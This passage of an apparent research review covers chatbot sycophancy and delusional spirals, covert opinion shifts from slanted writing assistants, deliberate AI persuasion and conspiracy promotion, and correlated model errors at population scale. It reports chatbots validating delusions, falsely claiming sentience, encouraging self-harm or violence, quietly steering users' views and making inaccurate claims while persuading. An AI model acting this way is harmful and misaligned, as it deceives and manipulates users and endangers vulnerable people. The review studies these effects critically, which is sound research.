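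The researchers could not explain why such conversations became more common. The increase was sharpest around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it continued gradually over several months. Users may have grown more willing to confide in Claude, or different people may have started leaving ratings.

Anthropic does not train its models on raw approval alone, so the researchers also tested one of its preference models. They wrote 360 artificial conversations that invited a distorting reply, generated 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to pick the best. Selecting replies this way barely changed how often they were distorting. The preference model did not favor distorting replies as strongly as users' ratings might suggest, but it did little to reduce them.

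### Nineteen people in delusional spirals

A sample of 1.5 million conversations can show roughly how often something happens but reveals little about any one person. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) instead examines a few people in detail, and it can't show how often something happens. It covers 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who had reported psychological harm from chatbots, or whose families had. One of the 19 died by suicide. Many came from a support group called the Human Line Project, and journalists referred others. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was usually GPT-4o.

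The team, which included a psychiatrist, read samples of the logs and drew up 28 codes for behaviors by the user or chatbot, such as endorsing a delusion or describing the chatbot as conscious. Google's Gemini 3 Flash then scored the messages against the codes from 0 to 10, using the three preceding messages as context. The researchers usually counted a code as present if the score was at least 7, but required at least 9 for the codes about self-harm and violence.

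They checked the model's work by coding 560 messages themselves. The model agreed with the majority of human raters 78% of the time. Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.57, close to the 0.61 among the human raters themselves. But some codes were much less reliable, and agreement on whether a chatbot had misrepresented its abilities was only 0.08. Two researchers also read every message that the model had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 flagged as suicidal, but only 82 of the 133 flagged as violent.

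Users expressed delusional thinking in 15.5% of their messages. The chatbots attributed grand significance to users or their ideas in 37.5% of their own messages, and claimed or implied that they themselves were sentient in 21.2%. All 19 users treated the chatbot as a person. One began by writing fiction with the chatbot and came to believe it was a sentient version of a character.

Moore and colleagues report signs of sycophancy in more than 70% of chatbot messages in one part of the paper and more than 80% in another. Both figures probably overstate the problem, because they include messages in which the chatbot summarised what the user had said, which a good listener also does. Such summaries made up 36.3% of chatbot messages.

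After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, conversations continued for more than twice as long, on average, as they did after other messages. Claims of sentience predicted conversations over 50% longer. Such messages may keep people talking, or the most attached users may both talk longer and invite more romance.

The chatbots handled crises inconsistently. When users voiced suicidal thoughts, the chatbots discouraged self-harm or suggested outside help in 56.4% of cases, and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. When users voiced violent thoughts, the chatbots discouraged them in only 16.7% of cases and encouraged violence in either 17% or 33.3%, as the paper reports both figures. These percentages come from a few dozen messages by a handful of very distressed people, so they are poor estimates of how chatbots respond in general.

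These findings cannot show how common delusional spirals are. The researchers recruited people whom a chatbot had apparently harmed and excluded logs that showed no sign of delusion, so every participant was bound to show some sign of it. The study also has no comparison group. Conversations in which people happily write romance or science fiction with a chatbot might receive many of the same codes, and Moore and colleagues caution that the codes cannot distinguish delusional conversations from others.

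### Counting users, patients and psychologists

The best-known estimate that counts people comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which reports that about 0.07% of users active in a given week, and 0.01% of messages, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, often with delusions or hallucinations, and mania is a state of abnormally high energy and mood. Raicu notes in *About Chatbot Psychosis* that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users at the time, so 0.07% would be about 560,000 people a week.

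The 560,000 figure covers people who seemed unwell, regardless of what ChatGPT said to them. To estimate how many had a delusion validated, we would also need to know how often ChatGPT responded badly. OpenAI says an update to GPT-5 reduced undesirable responses in difficult mental health conversations by 65%, but it does not give the rate before or after the update. On a set of over 1,000 test conversations, the share of acceptable responses rose from 27% to 92%. OpenAI chose those conversations because they were likely to cause failures, so neither percentage describes ordinary use.

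OpenAI also warns that its estimate is sensitive to measurement errors. Suppose that seven in every 10,000 users show signs of psychosis or mania, and that a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags one in 1,000 of everyone else. For every 10,000 users, it would correctly flag about six and wrongly flag about ten, so most of those flagged would be false alarms.

A study in *JAMA Psychiatry*, described by The Washington Times (2026), tested ChatGPT with 79 scripted statements that a person with psychosis might plausibly make and 79 ordinary statements for comparison. Every version tested often responded inappropriately to the psychotic statements, and the free version did worst. These results show that the weakness extends beyond a few people's logs, but the study didn't measure how often real users write such statements.

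Medical records offer more reliable evidence of illness, though they miss people who never seek treatment. *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* (2026) searched records at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in the United States for terms such as "ChatGPT" and found 73 patients with psychosis whose notes mentioned AI. Three raters judged that 28 of them had "AI psychosis", which is not a formal diagnosis. Another 17 had used AI without apparent harm, and the remaining 28 had delusions about AI but no record of having talked to a chatbot. Of the patients with AI psychosis, 60.7% were having their first psychotic episode, significantly more than in the other two groups.

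A Danish study covered the records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients, according to NR Times' *AI chatbots may worsen mental illness, study warns* (2026). Moore and colleagues report that a chatbot may have played a harmful role for 38 of them, or about 0.07%, which matches OpenAI's percentage only by coincidence. PsyPost's *AI and mental health* reports that doctors in the Danish hospitals did not routinely ask about chatbots, so the records include only cases that patients happened to mention. The number of such notes rose over time, but lead researcher Søren Dinesen Østergaard says in Aarhus University's *New research* that growing awareness among staff probably explains part of the increase.

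Surveys of clinicians can include cases that never reach a hospital. In a 2026 survey by the American Psychological Association, 15% of psychologists said that patients who used chatbots were developing distorted thinking or delusions. The share of patients affected could be much lower. If each psychologist saw 50 patients and 15% of psychologists had seen one such case, the rate among patients would be 0.3%. "Distorted thinking" is a much broader category than delusion. Epocrates, a medical information service, reports that only 1,242 of more than 19,700 invited psychologists completed the survey, and those who had seen a worrying case may have been more likely to reply.

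| Source | What it counted | Out of | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sharma and colleagues | Conversations with severe reality distortion potential | 1.5 million Claude conversations | 0.076% |
| Sharma and colleagues | Conversations with signs that distortion had taken hold | The same conversations | 0.048% |
| OpenAI | People showing possible signs of psychosis or mania | ChatGPT's weekly users | 0.07% |
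| *Characterizing artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis in a large academic medical setting* | Patients in a first psychotic episode | 28 patients with "AI psychosis" | 60.7% |
| American Psychological Association | Psychologists reporting distorted thinking or delusions among patients | Psychologists who replied | 15% |

### Whether chatbots cause the delusions

A chatbot could start a delusion in someone who would otherwise have stayed well, or worsen one that had already begun. It could also make little difference, because the person was becoming ill anyway and happened to be using a chatbot at the time. These explanations can fit the same chat log, and more than one may apply to the same person.

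Some cases do not begin with a chatbot. People have long had delusions about new technology, and Moore and colleagues cite a 1919 account of patients who believed a machine was controlling them. The 28 Vanderbilt patients who had delusions about AI but no record of using it may be a modern equivalent. In the Harvard Gazette's *What to make of AI psychosis* (2026), the psychiatrist John Torous said that what doctors see in emergency departments and clinics seems very different from what the press describes. Torous and two colleagues classify AI's role in a delusion as catalyst, amplifier, co-author or object.

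The Vanderbilt raters used the same four categories and chose "amplifier" for 64.3% of the patients with AI psychosis. That supports the view that chatbots usually worsen an existing problem, but the raters had to rely on clinicians' notes, which might contain little about how the delusion began.

*The Dynamics of Delusion*, a companion to Moore and colleagues' study that also used chat logs from 19 people, estimated how much each delusional message raised the odds of another. A delusional message from the user had a strong effect on the chatbot, but it faded quickly. The chatbot's effect on the user was weaker at first but lasted longer, and on average it multiplied the odds of a delusional message by about 1.5. The chatbot's own earlier delusional messages had the largest effect, roughly tripling the odds that its next message would endorse a delusion. Part of the problem may therefore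 be that a chatbot stays consistent with what it has already said, which training it to agree less with users might not fix.

The order of the messages doesn't prove that the chatbot influenced the user. Suppose someone is becoming manic and drops hints that the coding system misses. The chatbot responds to the hints by endorsing a delusion, which the user then states openly in the next message. The chatbot's message would help predict the user's, even if the illness alone had produced both. The researchers acknowledge that hidden causes like this could affect their results.

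The evidence that chatbots can start a delusion is weaker. *You're Not Crazy* (Pierre, Gaeta and colleagues, 2025) describes a case of psychosis that first appeared while a patient was using a chatbot. A single case cannot show whether the psychosis would have developed without the chatbot. Michigan Medicine's *AI and psychosis* notes that psychosis often begins when a trigger such as a drug, a bereavement or a break-up affects someone already vulnerable. A chatbot might be another trigger, or it might just be present when one occurs.

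The high proportion of first episodes at Vanderbilt has possible explanations other than harm from chatbots, though it looks like stronger evidence. Psychosis most often begins between the ages of 18 and 21, and Michigan Medicine reports that 22% of Americans that age use generative AI for mental health advice, so many people having a first episode would be using chatbots even if chatbots were harmless. The comparison with patients who had used AI without apparent harm helps address this, but there were only 17 such patients. Clinicians may also ask more questions about a first episode than about a relapse, which would make them more likely to record a chatbot's involvement.

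The Vanderbilt study also notes that most cases of AI psychosis came after OpenAI released GPT-4o in May 2024. This is weak evidence against GPT-4o in particular. More than half of the 40 months searched came after the release, so most cases probably would have too, even if the model had no effect. ChatGPT's growing popularity would have further increased the share of cases after the release.

Better evidence would have to establish whether the symptoms or the chatbot's validation came first. If chatbots start delusions, some people with no earlier symptoms should become ill after a chatbot begins to support an outlandish idea, and this should happen more often than among similar people whose chatbots challenge such ideas. If chatbots mainly worsen delusions, the symptoms should come first but become more severe or last longer when the chatbot validates the delusions. If chatbots make little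 difference, heavy use should tend to follow the first symptoms, and the chatbot's responses should not affect how the illness develops.

Researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, and Stanford plan to compare patients' chat logs with their mental health histories and treatment records (UCSF, 2026). This comparison could show the order of events much better than logs alone, though people who were already deteriorating might still have sought out the most validating conversations.

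Random assignment would remove that problem. A company that A/B tests a more and a less sycophantic model for commercial reasons could also compare how many users in each group later show signs of psychosis. If the normal weekly rate is 0.07%, a test with a little over two million users in each group would have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% increase. ChatGPT has enough users for that, but the company would still need medical histories to distinguish a new illness from the worsening of an existing one.

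## Can an AI shift opinions without the user noticing?

In short experiments, an AI can shift users' opinions without their noticing. People who wrote with the help of a slanted AI moved towards its views, and most of them thought its suggestions were balanced. The view came from the AI, unlike in delusional spirals, where the false belief usually comes from the user. It is still unknown whether ordinary chatbots have the same effect over months.

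An AI can influence opinions in at least three ways, which can overlap. The first is deliberate persuasion, in which someone instructs a model to change people's minds, as a political campaign might. The second is a built-in slant in a model's ordinary answers, which training can produce without anybody intending it. The third is influence through writing help, in which an AI suggests words for a user's own text, and the user expresses a view the AI supplied and may later come to hold it. Most experiments on writing help used assistants that researchers had heavily slanted on purpose, so they show what such tools could do, but not what the assistants in today's email programs are doing.

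### Writing with a slanted assistant

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known early experiment on AI writing help. The researchers asked 1,506 people in the United States to reply to a Reddit-style post about whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The rest had an assistant, based on OpenAI's early model GPT-3, that suggested a continuation whenever they paused. Hidden instructions made the assistant argue for social media with about half of these people and against it with the others.

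In a survey afterwards, 45% of those who had used the favourable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone (*d* = 0.22). The critical assistant moved opinions the other way by a similar amount (*d* = 0.19). The two assistants differed only in the side they took, so using an AI can't by itself explain these shifts. Convenience doesn't fully explain what people wrote, either. On average they wrote 63% of their sentences without accepting any suggestion, and even those who spent four to six minutes on the post tended to favour the assistant's side.

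Few participants noticed that the assistant's suggestions were unbalanced, much as people tend to miss the bias of agreeable chatbots. Only 10% noticed when the assistant agreed with their own view, compared with 30% when it argued against them.

Jakesch and colleagues asked people only after the task what their opinions had been before it, and the assistant seems to have influenced those answers too. Because participants were randomly assigned, the comparison between groups is still valid, but the study can't show how much any individual's opinion changed.

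Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues, including several of the same researchers, addressed this problem in two experiments with 2,582 people, published in *Science Advances* in March 2026. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes both. In the first, people wrote about standardised testing in schools. On a five-point scale, those whose autocomplete favoured testing ended up almost half a point closer to the AI's position than those who wrote without suggestions. A third group read a list of the AI's arguments before writing, which had a weaker effect, so the arguments alone don't account for the whole shift.

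In the second experiment, the researchers recorded 1,097 people's opinions weeks before having them write about the death penalty, voting rights for people convicted of serious crimes, genetically modified organisms or fracking. The opinions of participants with a slanted assistant shifted towards the view it was slanted towards, while the control group's did not change.

About three-quarters of the people who received suggestions called them "reasonable and balanced", according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*. Most also denied that the assistant had influenced them. Warnings made no detectable difference, whether people read them before writing or just after. It is unclear how specific the warnings were. Science News compares them to ChatGPT's standard notice that it can make mistakes, but in Scientific American's *AI autocomplete doesn't just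 change how you write*, the researcher Mor Naaman says the team told people that the AI was biased.

In the first experiment, opinions shifted even among the roughly 30% of users who accepted none of the AI's suggestions. Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Reactive Writers*. They interviewed 19 people while replaying recordings of their writing sessions, and analysed logs from 1,291 sessions. Writers often began judging the AI's suggestions before they had worked out their own ideas, then elaborated on those suggestions. They still felt in full control because they could edit anything.

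In the logs, topics that the assistant suggested were more likely to appear in the finished essay, even after the researchers accounted for text that writers had accepted directly. Part of this link may reflect the writer's influence on the assistant, which was continuing what the writer had already typed. But the interviews are consistent with the idea that a suggestion can set the subject of the next sentence even if the writer rejects its wording.

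### How AI help changes what readers think

Writing help can also misrepresent people's opinions without changing them. Suppose Nora mildly supports rent control and asks a chatbot to tidy up a message to her brother about it. If the new version sounds firmer, he may think she strongly supports rent control.

In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions* (first posted April 2026), Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues tested this with ordinary models that had no instruction to persuade anyone. In the main study, 1,501 British adults rated their agreement with political statements, listed their reasons and wrote a paragraph about each statement. Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT then wrote another paragraph based on the rating, the reasons or the participant's own paragraph, and participants could edit it until it reflected their opinion. They edited it only 23%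 of the time, and they preferred the AI's paragraph to their own in 63% of cases.

About 10,000 readers then judged the paragraphs without knowing that AI had written some of them. On 100-point scales, the AI-assisted writers seemed 4.5 points more extreme in their politics and 7.8 points more confident, and their paragraphs seemed 23.4 points more informative. All three models had similar effects. The distortion shrank but did not disappear when the AI worked from the writer's full paragraph. This built-in slant is unusual because it makes people on both sides sound more certain.

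When asked how acceptable various distortions would be, writers gave an average rating of 80.8 out of 100 to seeming clearer but only 35.0 to seeming more extreme. Röttger and colleagues considered whether writers kept the text anyway because they didn't realise that the AI could distort their views, or because they accepted the distortion in return for better prose.

To test the first explanation, the researchers recruited 669 new writers and warned some of them about the distortions, for example that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. The warnings had no reliable effect on how often writers edited the AI's text or preferred it. In another study, the researchers generated several versions of each paragraph and used a trained model to choose the one predicted to distort the writer's position least. This cut the added extremity from 7.4 points to 3.4, but writers preferred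 the AI's version in only 48.8% of cases, down from 58.9%. The less extreme paragraphs also made writers seem less clear and less confident than the usual AI versions did.

The results favour the second explanation, that writers were making a trade-off. They don't rule out ignorance, because Nora could read a general warning and still not know how her own message will sound to her brother. Instructing the AI to preserve the writer's position did not reliably help, so developers might have to give up some of the polish that users like in order to represent their positions accurately.

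In a study of 7,996 people, the AI-assisted paragraphs also shifted readers' opinions 1.41 points further on a 100-point scale than human-written ones did. The difference was 2.87 points where the AI had most changed how the writer came across, and undetectable where it had changed this least. This doesn't prove that the distortion itself persuaded people, because the AI changed impressions most when the human-written paragraph was weak, and a weak paragraph is easier to outperform.

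### Slanted answers

Conversations and search results can be slanted too. *AI summaries in online search influence users' attitudes* (2025) tested AI summaries on four publicly debated topics. People who saw a summary stressing benefits or harms reported attitudes closer to its position than people who saw no summary. The shift was larger when the summary was at the top of the page than in the middle.

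In *Biased AI can Influence Political Decision-Making* (2024), Democrats and Republicans chatted freely with a liberal, conservative or neutral model without being told it might be biased. Wise, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report in *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* that the biased models moved people's opinions and budget choices towards the models' side, even when this went against their own party. Recognising the bias gave people little protection.

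Wise and colleagues' own experiment shows that a chatbot can slant a discussion without using false or even different facts. They had 336 Americans discuss defence spending with one of three chatbots that gave the same accurate information. One framed it to favour cuts, another to favour increases, and the third was neutral. The two slanted chatbots moved average preferences in the intended directions. But a third of conservatives who talked to the chatbot favouring cuts, and more than half of liberals who talked to the one favouring increases, hardened their original position. This was a small, exploratory study of a single issue, and 178 of the 514 recruits did not finish, so these shares are rough.

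In all three studies, the researchers supplied the slant. The closest test of a chatbot's own slant is an experiment on feminism by Frantzi and colleagues, in which GPT-4o shifted people's opinions even without an assigned stance. The experiment covered only one model and one subject, so it can't show which way other chatbots lean.

### Deliberate persuasion in conversation

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) is the largest study of deliberate persuasion. Its three experiments involved 76,977 British adults, 19 models and 707 political issues. The researchers told each model to persuade the participant of a particular position, and conversations averaged about nine minutes. They then compared how strongly these participants and people who had no persuasive conversation agreed with the position.

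The average effect was 9.4 points on a 100-point scale. The researchers estimated that combining the most persuasive model, instructions and training would raise it to 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. A month after one of the experiments, 36 to 42% of GPT-4o's immediate effect remained. If the same fraction of the average effect lasted, 9.4 points would shrink to between three and four.

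Facts, or claims that sounded like facts, seemed to account for most of the persuasion. Telling a model to focus on information made it 27% more persuasive than telling it to be as persuasive as possible. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a further opinion shift of about 0.3 points. Microtargeting, or tailoring the argument to the individual, added less than one point, although it is among the most common fears about AI persuasion.

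The most persuasive conditions were also less accurate. Across the whole study, the average conversation contained 5.6 checkable claims, of which 16%, or about one, were inaccurate. In the most persuasive conditions, the average was 22.1 claims, of which 29.7%, or between six and seven, were inaccurate. The falsehoods were probably a by-product of making so many claims, because explicitly telling a model to fabricate information did not make it more persuasive.

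Changes in training can have a similar effect. A version of GPT-4o from March 2025 was 3.5 points more persuasive than one from August 2024, but its share of accurate claims was 12.5 percentage points lower. The March version may be the one that OpenAI restored after withdrawing the sycophantic update.

None of these figures is an estimate for ordinary use. The models were instructed to defend one position, whereas a chatbot that someone asks about housing policy usually has no such instructions. The participants were paid volunteers discussing an issue the researchers had chosen, and Hackenburg and colleagues doubt that many people would choose to have long political arguments with an AI. However, real users return to the same chatbot repeatedly, and the study did not test the effect of that. It also did not test whether people can be influenced without noticing, since a chatbot's purpose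 is fairly obvious when it argues for one side for nine minutes.

### When people resist

An AI is less persuasive when people believe it is politically against them. In *Perceived Political Bias in LLMs Reduces Persuasive Abilities* (DiGiuseppe and Robison, 2026), 2,144 Americans talked to ChatGPT about an economic belief that most academic economists reject, such as that rent control is beneficial or that tax cuts pay for themselves. The chatbot tried to talk them out of it while remaining truthful. Before the conversation, some participants read that ChatGPT's training data favoured sources aligned with the opposing party. The strongest version of this message added a photograph of Sam Altman with a politician from that party.

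Without a message, agreement with the mistaken belief fell by 1.20 points on a scale from 0 to 4. After the strongest message, it fell by 0.86 points, a 28% reduction in persuasion. The share of people who completely reversed their view dropped from 34.4% to 22.1%. Participants also wrote more and argued back more, which suggests that the message had put them on guard.

This result seems to conflict with the autocomplete experiments, where warnings failed. One difference is that DiGiuseppe and Robison's message gave people a partisan reason to resist. A vaguer message, that AI models have biases that companies try to correct, left people significantly more open to persuasion than the partisan ones did. Another difference is that a chatbot's argument invites a reply, while autocomplete offers words that users can adopt as their own.

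The finding is only partly reassuring. Even the strongest message left most of the persuasive effect intact, and the message also made people resist a chatbot that was arguing for the expert consensus. This kind of suspicion depends on which side the AI appears to support, so it would do little to protect people from errors that favour their own party.

### Correcting conspiracy beliefs

AI persuasion can also make people's beliefs more accurate. In 2024, Costello, Pennycook and Rand reported that conversations with an AI reduced belief in conspiracy theories, which many psychologists had considered almost immune to evidence. The effects in their two experiments were unusually large (*d* = 0.79 and 1.15).

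The same researchers have since replicated the result with 2,193 people in *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026). Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100. GPT-4 or GPT-5.2 then offered evidence against it. Average confidence fell from 80.5 to 69.6 in the first experiment, and from 80.5 to 65.9 in the second. Among people in the second experiment who instead discussed an unrelated subject, such as cats and dogs, it changed by only 1.4 points.

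The researchers also removed features of the conversation one at a time to see which ones mattered. When they told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning, confidence fell by only 3.8 points. Telling the AI to inform people instead of persuading them made no detectable difference, and a single tailored message kept an estimated 79% of the full conversation's effect. Telling people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds did not detectably weaken the effect either, though the experiment could have missed a moderate reduction. An AI can therefore change minds openly, and a change in someone's opinion is not evidence that the AI concealed anything.

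AI correction is less effective when facts are scarce. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, ran experiments within days of the attempted assassination of Donald Trump in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. Talking to the AI reduced conspiracy belief by 7.0 and 7.5 points compared with an unrelated conversation.

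One to two months later, the researchers asked the same people about different events. Those who had discussed the Trump attack with the AI were less likely to think the truth about a second attempt would stay hidden. Those who had discussed Kirk's death were no less suspicious about a later church shooting, but they scored slightly lower on a general measure of conspiracy belief.

The same method can also spread conspiracy theories. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited people who were unsure about a theory and told the AI to argue either for it or against it. A version of GPT-4o without its usual safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered belief by 12.1 points when it argued against it, and the difference in size could be due to chance. Participants considered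 the AI about equally unbiased whichever side it argued. The standard GPT-4o was almost as effective at promoting the theories, and its safeguards rarely stopped it from arguing for them.

Telling the standard model to use only accurate arguments gave some protection. Its effect when promoting conspiracy theories fell to 4.6 points, while its effect when debunking them stayed at about 11. GPT-5.2 almost always refused to promote them. When the AI had misled people, a second conversation that corrected its false claims brought their belief below its starting point. But those people learned that they had been deceived, which would not happen to a user whose views had drifted over a year.

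### Months of ordinary use

No field study found so far settles whether ordinary chatbot use shifts people's opinions over months. In *Long-term Measurements*, Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) review research on the lasting effects of chatbots. The controlled trials they describe lasted three to twelve weeks and measured outcomes such as loneliness, dependence and relationships, not political opinions. They note that manipulation research has focused on single sessions, and that persuasion spread over many sessions is harder to detect.

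The experiments on opinion were also short, as the table shows.

| Experiment | Kind of influence | Last measurement of opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Jakesch and colleagues | Slanted writing help | Same session |
| Williams-Ceci and colleagues | Slanted writing help | Soon after writing |
| Röttger and colleagues | Ordinary writing help | Readers only, straight after reading |
| Wise and colleagues | Slanted conversation | Same session |
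| Hackenburg and colleagues | Deliberate persuasion | One month |
| DiGiuseppe and Robison | Deliberate persuasion towards expert consensus | Same session |
| Costello and colleagues, on breaking events | Deliberate correction | One to two months, about other events |

A one-month follow-up leaves the effect of repeated use very uncertain. Suppose Nora has one conversation a month that moves her view on rent control by one point, and 40% of each shift remains a month later. If each shift keeps shrinking at that rate, her total shift will never exceed about 1.7 points. If the remaining 40% is permanent, her view will have moved 5.4 points by the end of her twelfth conversation. Both patterns fit the same one-month result, and both assume that the twelfth conversation is as persuasive as the first, which nobody has tested.

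## How do small effects add up across millions of people?

An effect too small to notice in one person can change the result of a close vote, or add hundreds of thousands of people to the extremes of opinion. To do so, the effect must last and must push people either in the same direction or away from the middle. Nobody has measured such a change across a population of chatbot users. The case for it rests on arithmetic, computer models and experiments on other kinds of influence.

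### A shifted average and a wider spread

In a hypothetical population of 100 million people, attitudes to rent control follow a normal, bell-shaped curve, with most people close to the average and few far from it. Half are in favour and half against. About 2.28 million people on each side hold strong views, meaning they are more than two standard deviations from the average.

Suppose 100 million people are evenly split on rent control, with normally distributed opinions, and a slanted chatbot moves everyone 0.05 standard deviations towards supporting it. That is about a quarter of the effect that slanted writing assistants had in experiments. Support rises from 50% to 52%, which means nearly two million people change sides. If strong views are those more than two standard deviations from the original average, the number of strong supporters rises by 284,000, or 12%, and the number of strong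 opponents falls by 257,000.

None of these people moved far. Those who changed sides had almost no preference before, and those who became strong supporters were already close to that threshold. The totals matter only if an outcome depends on a threshold, as a referendum result depends on 50%. If the public had started at 70 to 30, the same shift would have added 1.7 points to the majority without changing the result.

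A sycophantic chatbot with no slant of its own could widen the spread of opinion without shifting the average. Suppose it moves everyone 5% further from the middle, in whichever direction they already lean. The standard deviation then grows by 5%, and the proportion of people more than two of the original standard deviations from the middle, in either direction, rises from 4.55% to 2 × [1 − Φ(2/1.05)], or 5.68%. In a population of 100 million, that is about 1.13 million more people with strong views, although the average person has moved only 0.04 standard deviations.

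A survey that tracked only the average would miss this change because the movements cancel out, as with the people who grew certain of opposite hypotheses. The share in favour would also stay at 50%. To detect the change, the survey would have to report how widely opinions varied or how many people held extreme ones.

The spread of attitudes could also narrow. Conlon and Schwardmann found that an ordinary chatbot brought people's choices closer together despite its sycophancy. If ordinary use narrowed the spread by 5%, about 1.02 million fewer people would hold strong views. The effect might differ between topics, because choices converged less in tasks where the chatbot's first reply supported the user's leaning more.

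### Many small risks

A small risk can cause more total harm than a large one if far more people are exposed to it. *Sick individuals and sick populations* (Rose, 1985), a classic epidemiology paper, illustrates this with Down's syndrome. Mothers under 30 had a risk of only 0.7 per 1,000, but they accounted for 51% of cases because they had 78% of births. The risk was by far the highest for mothers aged 40 or over, who had only about 1% of births and 13% of cases.

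The same could be true of chatbots. Suppose in a given year 99 million ordinary users each have a 1 in 10,000 chance of making a serious mistake because a chatbot agreed with them, and a million vulnerable users each have a 1 in 200 chance. The ordinary users would make about 9,900 mistakes and the vulnerable users about 5,000. A company that fully protected every vulnerable user would prevent only about a third of the mistakes.

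Rose's argument has a limit. *Gains in life expectancy in the Australian population* notes that concentrating on high-risk people can be more efficient when they account for many of the cases. If the vulnerable users had a 1 in 50 chance of making a mistake, they would make 20,000 mistakes, about twice as many as everyone else. Delusional spiralling may be closer to this pattern, since chatbots often seem to worsen an existing problem. Bad advice about medication or savings, however, could harm almost anyone.

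Later evidence supports Rose's view that extremes move with the average. *The population mean predicts the number of deviant individuals* (1990) compared samples of adults from 52 populations. Average blood pressure correlated at 0.85 with the share of people with hypertension, and average alcohol intake correlated at 0.97 with the share of heavy drinkers. But the study used health measures and compared different populations at one time, so it doesn't show that a chatbot that moved average opinion would move the extremes by the same amount.

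Rose also pointed out that a cause can be hard to see when everyone is exposed to it. If everyone smoked 20 cigarettes a day, studies comparing people with and without lung cancer would lead researchers to conclude that the disease was genetic. Similarly, if everyone used equally sycophantic chatbots, comparing people who held a false belief with people who didn't would show who was most susceptible, but not what the chatbots had contributed.

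### When errors cancel

Individual errors cancel in an average if they are independent. Suppose *n* people estimate the same quantity, their typical errors are equally large, and any two people's errors have a correlation of ρ. The typical error of their average, as a fraction of one person's error, is √(ρ + (1 − ρ)/*n*). With 10,000 people and no correlation, this fraction is one-hundredth. If using the same chatbot raises the correlation to 0.1, the fraction rises to nearly a third, and adding more people barely reduces it.

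When people make errors in opposite directions, the errors offset each other only where the average decides the outcome, as in an election or a market. If one patient wrongly stops taking her tablets, her health doesn't benefit from another patient wrongly taking too many.

Using different chatbots may restore only a little independence, because chatbots tend to make similar mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions with known outcomes. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77. By the formula above, averaging the three forecasts would reduce the typical error by only 8%, compared with 42% if the errors were independent.

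The 0.77 probably overstates how similar the models are. When an unlikely event happens, every sensible forecaster is wrong in the same direction, even if they have nothing else in common. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) makes a similar point about question difficulty. Two unrelated models that both succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones will agree more often than you would expect from their overall accuracy.

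*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models both got a question wrong on one multiple-choice set, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the third expected if they picked wrong answers at random. Some wrong answers are more plausible than others, which would explain part of the agreement. But more accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. A user who checks one leading chatbot against another therefore gets some protection, but less than two independent opinions would give.

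To test whether people absorb these shared errors, Spiro also examined 179 questions on the forecasting site Metaculus that were open both before and after ChatGPT's launch in November 2022. The crowd's forecasts moved towards the models' answers, but movement towards the truth accounted for this. The test had only a 23% chance of detecting an influence as small as the one it estimated. Metaculus forecasters were also much more accurate than the models, so they had little reason to defer to the models.

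Other sources of information can dilute a chatbot's error. If Nora bases a quarter of her opinion on a chatbot, an eight-point slant in its answers moves her by two points. This protection weakens if her other sources, such as her brother and the websites she reads, have relied on the same chatbot.

### How people pass altered views on

The best evidence that small effects spread between people comes from experiments on voting. On the day of the 2012 US presidential election, Facebook showed most of its adult American users a reminder to vote but withheld it from a small random group. *Social influence and political mobilization* (Jones, Bond and colleagues, 2017) matched 15 million users to public voting records. The reminders raised turnout by 0.24 percentage points, producing an estimated 90,000 extra votes. Close friends of people who got the reminder were also more likely to vote, which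 added about 180,000 more. In a similar experiment in 2010, the figures were 60,000 and 280,000.

These experiments measured the behaviour of real people, but the totals are rough. The margin of error for the direct effect in 2012 runs from 0.03 to 0.44 points, or about 11,000 to 160,000 votes. How a message appears also matters. A banner at the top of the page influenced recipients' friends, but stories lower down had no detectable effect on them. In-person influence can be stronger. *Social networks and voter turnout* cites an experiment in which canvassers spoke to one of two voters in a household, and 60% of the effect passed to the other. None of these messages came from a chatbot, and voting once is very different from gradually changing an opinion.

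The main evidence on opinions that AI has altered comes from modelling. *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* (Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues, first posted in May 2026) starts with a test of real AI systems. Nine language models drafted or improved social media posts on 13 contested topics, using text that people had written. The models were instructed to preserve the writer's voice and meaning. Software then scored each text from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour).

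The models slanted the posts anyway, mostly in similar ways across companies. Google's Gemma, for example, made posts more favourable to feminism and less favourable to atheism. A model's stated opinion on a topic correlated only moderately with its slant (0.41). The models expressed positive opinions of atheism but tended to make posts less favourable to it, so asking a chatbot for its views is a poor test of how it will edit.

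Tsirtsis and colleagues then modelled what would happen if people read these edited posts and wrote new ones. In each round, a person's opinion becomes:

λ × original opinion + (1 − λ) × average of friends' opinions after AI editing

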